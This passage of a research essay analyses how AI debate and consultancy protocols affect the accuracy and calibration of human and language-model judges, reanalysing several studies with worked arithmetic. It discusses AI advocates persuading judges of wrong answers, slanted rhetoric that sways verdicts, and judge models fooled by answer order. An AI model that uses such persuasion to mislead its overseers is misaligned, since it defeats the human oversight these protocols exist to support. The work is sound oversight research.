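Suppose, using invented numbers, that a consultant convinces the judge 90% of the time when defending the right answer and 60% of the time when defending the wrong one. If the consultant defends each equally often, then in 200 sessions the consultant convinces the judge 90 times of the right answer and 60 times of the wrong one. The answer is right in 90 of those 150 sessions, so a convinced judge should report 60% confidence. A judge who reports 90% is using the rate at which the consultant convinces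 when defending the right answer, without accounting for how often the consultant also convinces when defending the wrong one.

An opponent's rebuttal might undermine a few true cases and most false ones, so that 80% of true cases and 20% of false cases still convince the judge. In 200 sessions, half with true cases and half with false ones, the judge would be convinced by 80 true cases and 20 false ones, and should then state 80% confidence.

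How far a convincing case should move the judge depends only on the ratio between the two rates, which is 1.5 to 1 for the consultant (90 to 60) and 4 to 1 after the rebuttal (80 to 20). If a consultant were so skilled that every case convinced, true or false, the ratio would be 1 to 1 and the judge should stay at 50%. The judge's final confidence should also depend on the starting odds. If the advocate chose its own answer and was right three times in four, the odds would start at 3 to 1, and a convincing case with the 1.5 to 1 ratio would justify about 82% confidence.

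In this example, the judge is justified in being more confident after hearing the opponent. Debate can therefore work without making judges less confident, and a drop in confidence is not in itself a sign of success. A judge who reports 90% confidence after a consultancy and 70% after a debate has gone from 30 points overconfident to 10 points underconfident.

The judge in the consultancy can reach 60% only by allowing for an opposing case that nobody has presented. Psychologists have studied whether people do this.

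### One side of a lawsuit

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave 137 students summaries of six legal disputes and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The jurors were other students who had read the background and both sides' arguments. Most predictors read only the background, or the background and one side's arguments, and the instructions reminded them for every case that the jurors had seen more. The arguments added no new facts and were easy to anticipate from the background. Each student also gave a range meant to contain the true vote 90% of the time, and Brenner and colleagues treated a narrow range as a sign of confidence.

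Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Students who read one side were also more confident, giving narrower ranges than those who read both (10.4 votes compared with 11.1), but they were not more accurate. Predictions based on the plaintiff's arguments alone were off by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 18 for predictions based on both sides. Predictions based on the defendant's arguments alone were as accurate as those based on both.

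The effect on confidence is small, about two-thirds of a vote on a scale of 20, but it reappeared at the same size when 203 students watched actors deliver speeches of nearly four minutes each. Their ranges were 7.9 votes wide after one speech and 8.6 after both, although the difference in accuracy was not significant this time. Brenner and colleagues explain the narrower ranges after one speech by saying that one side's account is consistent, and people are surer of a consistent story than of a contradictory one. They cite earlier experiments in which people predicted how many games a baseball team would win and generally gave wider ranges when the information conflicted, such as good pitching with poor hitting.

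Hearing only one side had the largest effect in disputes where both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, which are also the disputes where a supervisor would most want to hear the other side.

In a last experiment, a simple rating task weakened that pull. All 149 students read only one side, but half of them rated whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger before making their predictions. Among students who skipped the rating, those who had read the plaintiff's side predicted 7.1 more plaintiff votes than those who had read the defendant's, compared with a gap of 2.7 among students who did the rating. On average, students rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker than the ones they had read, so they didn't think the absent side had a poor case, and apparently just hadn't been thinking about it until they were asked.

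These students were predicting other people's votes rather than finding the true answer, and the width of a range cannot be plotted on a calibration curve. An older experiment without advocates provides better evidence about calibration.

### Reasons against one's own answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are one-sided advocates for their own answers. They asked 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten questions, the volunteers simply chose an answer and stated a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. For the next ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option. Koriat and colleagues analysed the answers of 68 people and split the Brier score into its three parts.

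| | Ordinary instructions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |
| Brier score minus flat report | +0.013 | −0.012 |

Overconfidence fell from 9.1 points under ordinary instructions to 2.8 after people listed reasons. Higher accuracy accounted for 4.0 points of the drop and lower confidence for 2.3, although the rise in accuracy was not significant by itself. Under ordinary instructions, people would have scored better by stating 62.9% every time. After listing reasons, they scored better with their varying reports than they would have with one constant number.

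All the volunteers listed reasons in the second half, so practice might explain the gain. In a second experiment with 200 people, Koriat and colleagues varied the order of the questions and found no practice effect. People chose an answer first, then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each. Reliability did not improve among those who wrote a supporting reason (0.020 before, 0.018 after). It improved significantly among those who wrote a contradicting reason, from 0.015 to 0.009. Among those who wrote both, it went from 0.012 to 0.006, an equal drop that was not significant. Koriat and colleagues concluded that only contradicting reasons help, and that effort alone does not, since writing a supporting reason also takes effort. The results support a difference between contradicting and supporting reasons better than a difference between writing a contradicting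 reason and writing both, which may be due to chance.

In the first experiment, confidence correlated strongly (0.66) with the strength of the first reason people gave for their chosen answer, and not at all (0.00) with the strength of the first reason for the other answer. Koriat and colleagues infer that having to write contrary reasons made people less sure overall, while the supporting reasons still determined which answers they were surer of.

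### Missing evidence or general caution

If calibration improves when an opponent joins, there are at least two possible reasons. The opponent may supply evidence that the first advocate left out, such as a passage of the story that contradicts the claim. Or judges may report lower confidence simply because they hear disagreement, regardless of what the opponent says or who is right.

The two explanations predict different things, as another invented example shows. Judges make 100 judgments after hearing one advocate. They state 95% confidence on 40 of them and are right on 28, and state 65% confidence on the other 60 and are right on 33. Then an opponent joins.

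| | One advocate | Opponent only makes judges cautious | Opponent supplies missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surest 40 judgments, stated and actual | 95%, right 70% | 75%, right 70% | 95%, right 90% |
| Other 60 judgments, stated and actual | 65%, right 55% | 55%, right 55% | 65%, right 70% |
| Overall accuracy | 61% | 61% | 78% |
| ECE | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

When an opponent only makes judges more cautious, they report lower confidence in the same choices, and the points of the calibration curve move left. Accuracy does not change, and neither does AUROC as long as the judges' confidence reports keep the same order. When the opponent supplies missing evidence, judges make better choices and the points move up. In this example caution produces the lower ECE, so anyone who looked only at ECE would prefer the opponent who added no evidence. Caution improves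 calibration only for judges who were already overconfident, and it can make a calibrated judge underconfident.

A comparison of accuracy at high confidence needs to cover the same share of judgments with and without an opponent. Suppose a judge reports 99% confidence in 20 judgments, of which 80% are correct, and 91% confidence in another 20, of which 60% are correct. If an opponent's disagreement lowers every reported confidence by eight points, only the first 20 still pass a 90% threshold, and accuracy above the threshold rises from 70% to 80% even though no verdict changes. Accuracy among the 40 most confident judgments stays at 70%, whereas an opponent who supplied evidence would raise it.

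Researchers can also split the judgments by whether the first advocate was right. If the second advocate provides useful evidence, the judge's confidence in the first advocate's answer should fall when that answer is wrong and stay the same or rise when it is right. If the second advocate only makes the judge more cautious, confidence should fall in both cases. A cleaner test would be a control condition in which the second advocate announces disagreement but gives no argument or quotation.

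Both explanations can be partly true. Caution alone cannot explain the results of the hidden-text debates run by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, because judges were also right more often than in consultancies. But we cannot tell from the higher accuracy how much of the better calibration came from the evidence.

### AI advice with one side and with both

Studies of ordinary AI advice provide further evidence, because some of them vary the number of sides and little else. Most of the one-sided studies find that explanations persuade people more than they inform them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people follow the AI's predictions more often, with no meaningful benefit to average accuracy or confidence calibration. People's reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as their reliance on right ones,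 and sometimes more. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the advice in stages. Their confidence rose across the stages, though the effect was weak, and the explanation added no accuracy beyond the bare prediction. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Steyvers and colleagues found in a study of 301 participants that longer explanations raised people's confidence in the AI's answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

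Explanations do not always raise confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.70 with an explanation of the verdict, 5.78 with an explanation about uncertainty and 5.78 with no explanation. These differences could easily be due to chance.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared showing people one side of the argument with showing them both. Participants each judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool readers. One group of 16 saw a ChatGPT explanation of whether the claim was true, which was right 78% of the time. Another group of 16 saw ChatGPT argue for and against the claim, side by side. When the single explanation was wrong, the first group judged 35% of claims correctly and the second group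 56%. When it was right, the first group judged 87% correctly and the second 73%.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar comparison on hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 25 high-school graduates in each condition. Each participant saw eight AI answers, four of them wrong. Those who read only an argument for the answer accepted 74.0% of the right answers and 58.0% of the wrong ones. Those who read arguments for and against it accepted 67.7% of the right answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones. The drop in accepted wrong answers was significant in a model that allowed for differences between people and problems, but the difference in overall accuracy, about 58% with one argument and 60% with both, was not.

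These figures can replace the invented rates in the rational judge calculation with rates measured from real people. For Si and colleagues, the table shows how often people agreed with the single explanation's verdict, whether or not they had seen the explanation.

| | Sided with the AI's answer when it was right | Sided with it when it was wrong | Confidence justified if the AI is wrong half the time |
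|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, one side | 87% | 65% | 57% |
| Si and colleagues, both sides | 73% | 44% | 62% |
| Palod and colleagues, one side | 74% | 58% | 56% |
| Palod and colleagues, both sides | 68% | 47% | 59% |

Hearing both sides made people less likely to accept the AI's answer, whether right or wrong, as would be expected if it made them more cautious. But they rejected more wrong answers than right ones, so the second argument also gave them a little information. Justified confidence rose by five points in one study and three in the other, far less than the rise from 60% to 80% in the invented example.

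The gain from arguing both sides also depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the rates at which people accepted answers in Si and colleagues' study, arguments for both sides beat a single explanation only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time. For Palod and colleagues, the threshold is about 36%. Two-sided advice therefore has an advantage when a consultant is wrong half the time, but would not with an assistant that is right 90% of the time. This assumes people would accept answers from a better assistant at the same rates, though they would probably trust it more.

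Neither study settles what happens to calibration. Si and colleagues converted confidence ratings on a five-point scale to values from 0 to 1. Average confidence in wrong judgments was above 0.6, which they call overconfident, though the scale is as ambiguous as the ratings in some of the debate experiments. People who read one explanation or both were less confident than people who read search results, whether their judgments were right or wrong. Palod and colleagues collected a confidence rating with each judgment, but their comparisons are based on which answers people accepted. ChatGPT was also a poor advocate in Si and colleagues' study. When asked to argue against a claim, it sometimes wrote that the claim was true. In 27% of the reasons that Si and colleagues analysed, participants had noticed that the two sides agreed, a useful clue that a capable opponent would not give them.

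A single assistant can still appear to help people without an opponent. Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one turn of conversation with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered what they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest, a strategy that will stop working once models know everything their users know.

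Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people and questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right on three of each person's four questions, and participants knew that it was right most of the time. Half of them read the model's arguments for both options before talking to it. Those who read both sides moved 1.07 log-odds towards the model's answer, compared with 1.60 for the others. Someone who started at 50% would therefore end at 74% instead of 83%. Those who read both sides were more often right when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy (73% against 69%) was not significantly better.

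The people who saw arguments had a significantly worse Brier score, 0.376 against 0.329 for those who saw none. Both scores look implausibly high, because someone who was right 73% of the time and always claimed certainty would score only 0.27 on the formula given earlier. Recchia and colleagues almost certainly added the squared errors for both options, which doubles the score. Halving gives about 0.19 and 0.16. If each group had reported its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, the scores would have been about 0.20 and 0.21. Varying their confidence therefore improved the score by roughly 0.05 for people who saw no arguments and only 0.01 for those who did.

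This result fits an explanation based on general caution better than one based on missing evidence. The arguments reduced people's trust in the model, and Recchia and colleagues found no significant evidence that they reduced it more when the model was wrong. Because the model was right three times in four, much of the trust that people lost had been justified. However, each side argued only once and neither answered the other, so participants never saw the rebuttals that are supposed to expose a false case.

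## Human judges with prior beliefs, and judges of slanted arguments

People already hold opinions about many of the disputes a supervisor might have to settle, unlike the plot of a science-fiction story they haven't read. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued the cases, and each protocol ran for 448 sessions, so the average judge took part in about 13 sessions in total.

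Comparing Brier scores from before and after the sessions shows how far each protocol moved the judges.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score before the session | 0.272 | 0.266 |
| Brier score after the session | 0.231 | 0.335 |
| Accuracy after the session | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Brier score of a flat-report judge with that accuracy | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| Judges' score minus flat report | +0.021 | +0.095 |

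Before the sessions, judges under both protocols scored slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. They scored slightly better after a debate and much worse after a consultancy, so talking to a consultant made their stated probabilities less accurate.

The final gap between the protocols, 0.104, is unlikely to be due to chance. Squared errors lie between 0 and 1, so the standard error of the gap would be at most about 0.033 if the sessions were independent. The sessions were not fully independent because the same people judged many claims, but errors would have to be strongly correlated across sessions for chance to explain the whole gap.

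### How much of the gap is confidence

The two flat-report scores differ by 0.030, which is the part of the gap due to higher accuracy after debates. The remaining 0.074, about seven tenths of the gap, comes from the confidence judges attached to their answers. Under both protocols, judges scored worse than if they had reported their average accuracy every time, slightly after debates and substantially after consultancies.

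This split probably gives confidence too much credit. If every judge had given a rating of 91 after every consultancy, their score would have matched the observed 0.335. If they had also given 91 after every debate, where they were right 70.1% of the time, their score would have improved to about 0.252. Most of the improvement, 0.083 out of 0.104, can therefore come from judges being right more often while reporting the same confidence. Under the flat-report comparison, that gain counts as an improvement in confidence.

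Real judges did not all say 91, so the example only shows what is possible given the scores. The average rating under each protocol would help explain the difference in calibration. If the averages were about equal, the better calibration after debates would be mostly a by-product of better verdicts. If judges were clearly less sure after debates, the opponent would also have changed how judges assessed their own judgment.

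The 0–100 scale is ambiguous, and changing how it is read could also widen or narrow the gap, depending on how many right answers came with low ratings. A right answer rated 20 adds 0.64 to the sum of squared errors if the rating is a percentage, but only 0.16 if 0 means a coin toss. A wrong answer rated 90 adds 0.81 on the first reading and 0.90 on the second. The Brier score also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because a constant rating of 29 would have given the consultancy judges the same 0.335 as a constant 91. Overconfidence is the more likely explanation, because people seldom think an answer they have just chosen is probably wrong.

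Rahman and colleagues' breakdown of the consultancy results implies that judges who ended up agreeing with the consultant were right about 56% of the time, so a convinced judge could justify about 56% confidence. The results for one-sided explanations in Si and colleagues and in Palod and colleagues imply similar figures, 57% and 56% respectively. Since judges in the consultancy experiment were right 60% of the time overall, those who ended up disagreeing with the consultant must have been right more often than those who agreed, and so had better grounds for confidence.

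### Did prior beliefs matter?

Judges with mainstream beliefs were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debates than after consultancies, while sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate. The two groups were about equally accurate after debates. After consultancies, the odds that a mainstream judge was right were 0.70 times those of a sceptic, whereas one would expect higher odds for mainstream judges if their beliefs protected them from a misleading advocate.

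Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may even out the differences between belief groups, but their evidence is weak. When they tested whether the effect of belief depended on the protocol, the estimated odds ratio was 1.55 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13). The interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with debate helping both groups equally.

They also had two language models label the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. Both models found conflicting evidence, meaning evidence that contradicts a claim, in 67% of debates. In consultancies, they found it less often when the consultant was wrong than when the consultant was right (43% against 52% for sceptical judges, 48% against 56% for mainstream ones). So debates contained conflicting evidence more often, as they should if an opponent supplies what a single advocate leaves out. But the labels describe only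 the arguments, so it is still possible that judges merely became more cautious.

The NeurIPS version of the study adds claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues report that debate consistently improved accuracy and calibration, with an advantage over consultancy of 4% to 10% across the two topics. The COVID-19 gap is ten points, so the 4% figure is presumably for climate. At accuracies near 60%, a gain of four points lowers the Brier score by only about 0.01 for a judge who reports the same confidence on every claim.

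### Little-known science

Carro and colleagues wrote ten specific questions on each of their ten little-known developments, which include mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules) and supersonic passenger aircraft. Each question has a true answer that fits a true general view of the topic and a false answer that fits a false one. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will tend to accept that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market.

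The 507 participants were English speakers from Prolific, an online panel of people paid to take part in research. In each condition, about half held the true general view of their topic and the rest held the false one.

| Condition | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with a group discussion to follow | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, with a discussion with two AI models to follow | 50.5% | 54.3% |
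| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The third and fourth rows give accuracy before the discussions began. After correcting for the number of tests, Carro and colleagues found a significant rise in accuracy only in the plain debate condition (p = 0.028) and no gain from consultancy.

The debate group's low initial accuracy may have been partly due to chance. Because true and false general views were balanced, about half the judges in each group should have started out right, and in the other four groups about half did. The debate group's percentages fit 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. If many of them were guessing and were unlucky at first, guessing again after the debate would have moved accuracy back towards 50% even if no one had learned anything. That could account for up to 9 of the 16 percentage points gained.

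Pooling the three groups that answered the same question before and after reading a debate gives a steadier estimate. Counts inferred from the percentages suggest that 157 of these 324 people (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right after it. This ten-point gain is smaller than the headline figure but is based on more than three times as many people.

The comparison between debate and consultancy is less certain than the separate tests make it look. A significant rise in one group and no significant change in the other do not establish a difference between the two. The pooled debate judges finished ten points ahead of the consultancy judges, but the consultancy percentages are consistent with a sample of only 80 people, and a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from −2 to +22 points. Debate probably did better here, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

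The judges who answered a different question after the debate did about as well as those who answered the question under debate. Carro and colleagues infer that the benefit transfers, since a judge who learns that supersonic airliners did fly can also work out that an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. They had told the debaters to keep to one general view throughout, which makes such transfer easier. However, the 58.4% is not significantly above chance, and the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data are also consistent with a large loss.

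### Confidence as a filter

Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Carro and colleagues pooled the plain debate group with the people who were about to discuss the debate in groups, then discarded judgments below a confidence threshold. Accuracy was 61.3% with no threshold, 74.0% for ratings of at least 75, and 75.0% for ratings of at least 85. Only 27.6% of the judgments had ratings of at least 85.

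These percentages fit 217 judgments. Of the 60 rated 85 or more, 45 (75%) were right, compared with 56% of the other 157. This 19-point difference would be unusual if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, but the signal is modest. The 60 highly rated judgments include 34% of all the right answers and 18% of the wrong ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58 with 85 as the only cut-off.

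The ratings are more useful for ranking judgments than for estimating the probability that a judgment is correct. People who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right three times in four. They were therefore at least 10 points overconfident if the rating is the percent chance of being right, or at least 17 points if a rating of 0 means a 50% chance.

The paper's main text gives no matching curve for consultancy. The rise from 61.3% to 75.0% therefore shows that confidence is informative after a debate, but not whether it would be less informative after hearing one advocate. Consultancy judges were right only 48.8% of the time, so their curve would start about 12 points lower in any case.

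Group votes provide another, rougher test of whether confidence helps. Carro and colleagues combined individual judgments into votes after the fact, either counting judges equally or weighting their votes by confidence. Simple voting went from 43.1% right before the debate to 62.5% after it, and weighted voting from 45.8% to 65.3%. The percentages fit 72 groups, so weighting got two more groups right than simple voting both before and after the debate. On these small numbers, the debate did not make confidence more useful for combining votes.

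People who began with low confidence gained about four points more accuracy from debate than people who began with high confidence. Carro and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the two groups, and the low-confidence group gained more each time, but none of the differences was significant.

### Believing that the adviser is usually right

A judge can also hold a prior belief about the adviser. In both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, participants knew that the AI was usually right (its answer was correct for three questions in four), and they stated their confidence as probabilities before and after consulting it.

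In the first experiment, talking to the model moved participants towards its answer by an average of 1.51 log-odds when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. For someone who started at 50%, that means moving to about 82% and 69%. A person who learned only that the model is right three times in four should move by 1.10 log-odds, from 50% to 75%. The average participant moved more than the track record justified when the model was right and less when it was wrong, so the conversations provided some information.

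Some of that information came from cross-examination. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations after which participants answered correctly even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, participants drew contradictory statements out of the model, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. In 20 others, the model simply argued for the right answer this time. Cross-examination worked because the model was inconsistent, so it would fail against a model that kept to one coherent false account.

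In the second experiment, people could look for contrary evidence themselves. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. Participants set a probability on a slider, read an answer written by GPT-4, set the slider again, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and then gave a final probability. Half also received research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

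Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research than when they had only read it, even when the answer was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. The same pattern appeared in the later of two recruitment waves, when participants could earn $15 for each right answer. The list of research questions did not help, as participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Ten people who used only web searches, with no AI answer, also averaged 73%.

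Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suspect that participants became surer whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. But a wrong answer can contain many true statements. For example, an argument for the wrong translation of a Lojban sentence may get most of the words right, and a person who checks those words one by one will keep finding support for the argument without testing its conclusion. An opposing debater would have a reason to point out the mistranslated word.

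### Slanted arguments in detective stories

Liu and colleagues included the opponent that those researchers lacked, but their judges' confidence was still uninformative. They built 68 debates from four detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of the debates, one side used rhetoric unrelated to the evidence. Sometimes this was the side accusing the true culprit, and sometimes it was the other. Each of the 369 participants read one debate.

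Accuracy did not rise meaningfully with confidence. The 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 on the seven-point scale were right less than half the time. Given the sample size, their true accuracy might be slightly above half, but is unlikely to exceed about 60%.

The rhetoric shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Among the 297 judges who read slanted debates, the odds of choosing the slanted side rose by 19% with each extra point of confidence (p = 0.048). That result only just passes the usual threshold for significance, and it could mean either that the rhetoric made people surer as it won them over or that people who judge quickly and confidently are easier to win over.

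Judges had trouble telling slanted debates from unslanted ones. Of those who read slanted debates, 55% reported noticing some bias, but so did 49% of those who read debates without any. Self-assessed skill did not identify the better judges either. People who described themselves as very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, against 58% for those with little familiarity. Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of self-reported expertise, so this one difference (p = 0.048) may be due to chance.

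Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about debate from these results. The experiment had no consultancy arm, so it can't show whether a single accuser would have misled the same judges more or less. Liu and colleagues also showed each slanted version to six language models and kept it only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the slanted side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to arguments that had already swayed at least one language model. An AI debater that wasn't told to argue this way might rarely do so, or might learn to do it better.

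The opponents in the slanted debates also had no chance to react, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the slanted side's speeches and kept the other side's original ones. This isolates the effect of the rhetoric, but a live opponent could have pointed out what the slanted side was doing.

### Why confidence worked in one study and not in the other

The most confident judgments in the science debates and in the detective debates can be compared fairly because they made up similar shares of all judgments. Ratings of 85 or more were 27.6% of the judgments in Carro and colleagues' pool, and ratings of 6 or 7 were 29.0% of those in Liu and colleagues' study. Judges were right 75% of the time in the first group and less than 50% in the second. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, and the different rating scales can't explain it, because the comparison uses only the order of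 the ratings.

Slanted rhetoric does not explain why the detective judges were so often wrong. The slant favoured the true and the false side in equal numbers of debates, and accuracy was almost the same with and without it. Calculated from the reported figures, accuracy was about 52% overall and 51% among the 72 people who read the plain debates.

The choice of questions probably matters more. For each story, Liu and colleagues made the second suspect the innocent person readers had most often thought guilty. They also gave each side a similar number of reasons to argue from and allowed no new evidence in the rebuttals. A judge could follow the arguments sensibly and still choose the wrong person.

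*The Diamond Necklace*, one of the four stories, illustrates this. The thief wore pointed heels that mark the carpet, while an innocent guest, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Among the judges who explained their choice, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. Many of those 16 reasoned that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pockets. Neither side needed to invent a fact, and the pockets could reasonably make a judge confident in the wrong answer.

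Judges who explained themselves were right 72% of the time on the easiest story and only 29% on the hardest. If a story's arguments point to the wrong suspect, the judges they persuade most will be the surest and the most often wrong. Suppose that on one story 70% of judges are right, rising to 80% among the surest, and that on another 30% are right, falling to 20% among the surest. Pooling the two stories gives 50% accuracy at every level of confidence, even though confidence tracked how one-sided the case seemed in both. This may have happened here, though only the relation between confidence and accuracy within each story could confirm it.

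The differences between stories also cast doubt on the study's finding about speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the order. But they fixed the order within each story, so the true side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The two where it spoke first are also the two where judges who explained themselves did best. The 22-point difference could come from the order, the stories or both.

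In the science debates, a strong case was a better guide to the truth. The claims concerned real developments, and the false side had to defend a false general view for three turns against an opponent that could read and answer each earlier argument. The debaters' training may also have helped. Carro and colleagues note that models trained to be truthful tend to drift towards a shared position, and they had to instruct the debaters to keep to their sides. Such models may make a weaker case for a falsehood, which would give judges a clue they would not get from a model that argued equally well for either side. The participants' prior knowledge cannot have contributed much, since they were right only about half the time before the debates.

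## Language models as judges

Training an AI system on judges' verdicts takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so researchers also run debates with a weaker language model as the judge. If the model's confidence behaved like a person's, they could study calibration without recruiting human judges. Whether it does depends partly on how they obtain the model's confidence.

### Two ways to get a number from a model

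Khan and colleagues took their model judge's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens A and B, rescaled to sum to one, while Carro and colleagues asked their models to state a number. Rescaling discards the probability the model gave to other ways of starting its reply. If the model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B a probability of 0.02, its confidence in A is 97% after rescaling, even though 0.38 of the probability went to other replies.

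Token probabilities and stated confidence can disagree because a token probability measures how likely the model is to give a verdict, not how likely that verdict is to be right. A model that would pick A almost every time for a given transcript has a token probability near 100% for A, even if it writes "65" when asked for its confidence. Written reasoning can widen the gap because it has usually determined the verdict by the time the model gives it.

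Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, compared one model's written confidence with its token probabilities. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, training it further on examples of the judging task, and taught it to write out its confidence. The probabilities it assigned to the tokens for the two debaters' names were still the best calibrated.

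### GPT-4-Turbo on the human judges' transcripts

Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the same transcripts that their human judges had seen. The model was overconfident in all four protocols, the static and interactive versions of debate and consultancy. The human judges were underconfident in debates, though the 95% ceiling on their scale may partly explain this.

The model was better calibrated in interactive debates, but Khan and colleagues think this is probably because it could read the human judge's messages. When they prepared older transcripts to fine-tune a different judge, they deleted the human judge's last message because it often revealed which answer the judge favoured. If the model picked up on such hints, its confidence partly reflected the human judge's.

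When Khan and colleagues discarded the model's less confident judgments, accuracy on the rest was higher for debate than for consultancy, whatever share they kept. In consultancy, even the few most confident judgments were not highly accurate. This is a worse problem than overconfidence alone, because recalibrating the confidence scores cannot fix it.

Swapping the positions of the two answers tests a judge's confidence without an answer key. Khan and colleagues expected GPT-4-Turbo's confidence to be near 50% on questions where the swap reversed its verdict. Average confidence was lower on those questions, but in 25% of cases the model reversed its verdict and remained more than 98% confident. It is unclear from their wording whether this is a quarter of all cases or of the reversals.

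When swapping the order of the two answers reverses a model's verdict, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so accuracy on such pairs is 50%. A model that is 98% confident in both verdicts is overconfident by 48 points. If this happens in a quarter of all cases, it alone adds 12 points to the model's average overconfidence. Averaging the model's probabilities over the two orders removes this error, because 98% for A in one order and 98% for B in the other average to 50% for each.

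Khan and colleagues also asked GPT-4-Turbo for several verdicts on the same transcript and took the majority. With three votes, accuracy in debate rose by four percentage points, which removed 19% of the errors. In consultancy, extra votes lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point. Voting cancels mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, so it doesn't help when the same persuasive case misleads the model every time. For the same reason, a unanimous vote after a consultancy would be poor evidence that the verdict is right.

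GPT-4-Turbo is several generations old, and a newer model might make these errors less often. The swap test and the comparison with people on the same transcripts still work on any model.

### A judge whose confidence trains the debaters

Arnesen and colleagues needed a calibrated judge because they used its confidence to train debaters. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model that anyone can download, and they argued over the same kind of hidden story that Khan and colleagues used. Each time the model in training spoke, the researchers sampled two speeches, continued the debate to the end from each, and recorded the judge's confidence in the model's side. They then trained the model to prefer the speech that led to higher confidence.

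The training target was not simply "speech 1 is better". If the two speeches lead to expected confidences r₁ and r₂, the model learns to prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))),

where 7 is a constant that they chose for debate. Suppose that two speeches are almost equally good and a calibrated judge ends up at 55% after one and 45% after the other. The target preference is then 67%. An overconfident judge who ends up at 99% and 1% produces a target of 99.9%, so the debater learns a nearly certain lesson from a nearly random difference.

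They also trained models on the logarithm of the judge's confidence, which Michael and colleagues used as each debater's score in their experiment. These models won only 41% of their debates against models trained on the confidence itself.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo was unsuitable as a judge. Its stated probabilities were overconfident and clustered near 0% and 100%. It also sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

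That rate of agreement limits the judge's accuracy. In 100 consultancies, the consultant defends the right answer in 50. If the judge agrees with the consultant 72 times, at least 22 of those agreements are with wrong answers. The judge therefore rejects at most 28 wrong answers and can be right at most 78 times. When it agrees, it is right at most 50 times in 72, so its confidence in those verdicts should average no more than 69%. Arnesen and colleagues note that the judge in Khan and colleagues' study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. By the same arithmetic, that judge's accuracy could not exceed 60%, and its confidence when it agreed should have averaged no more than 56%.

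Elasky and colleagues (2026), whose tasks included code, also found that a single advocate shifts weaker models towards agreement. According to Carro and colleagues, debate made little difference in that study when the opposing critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

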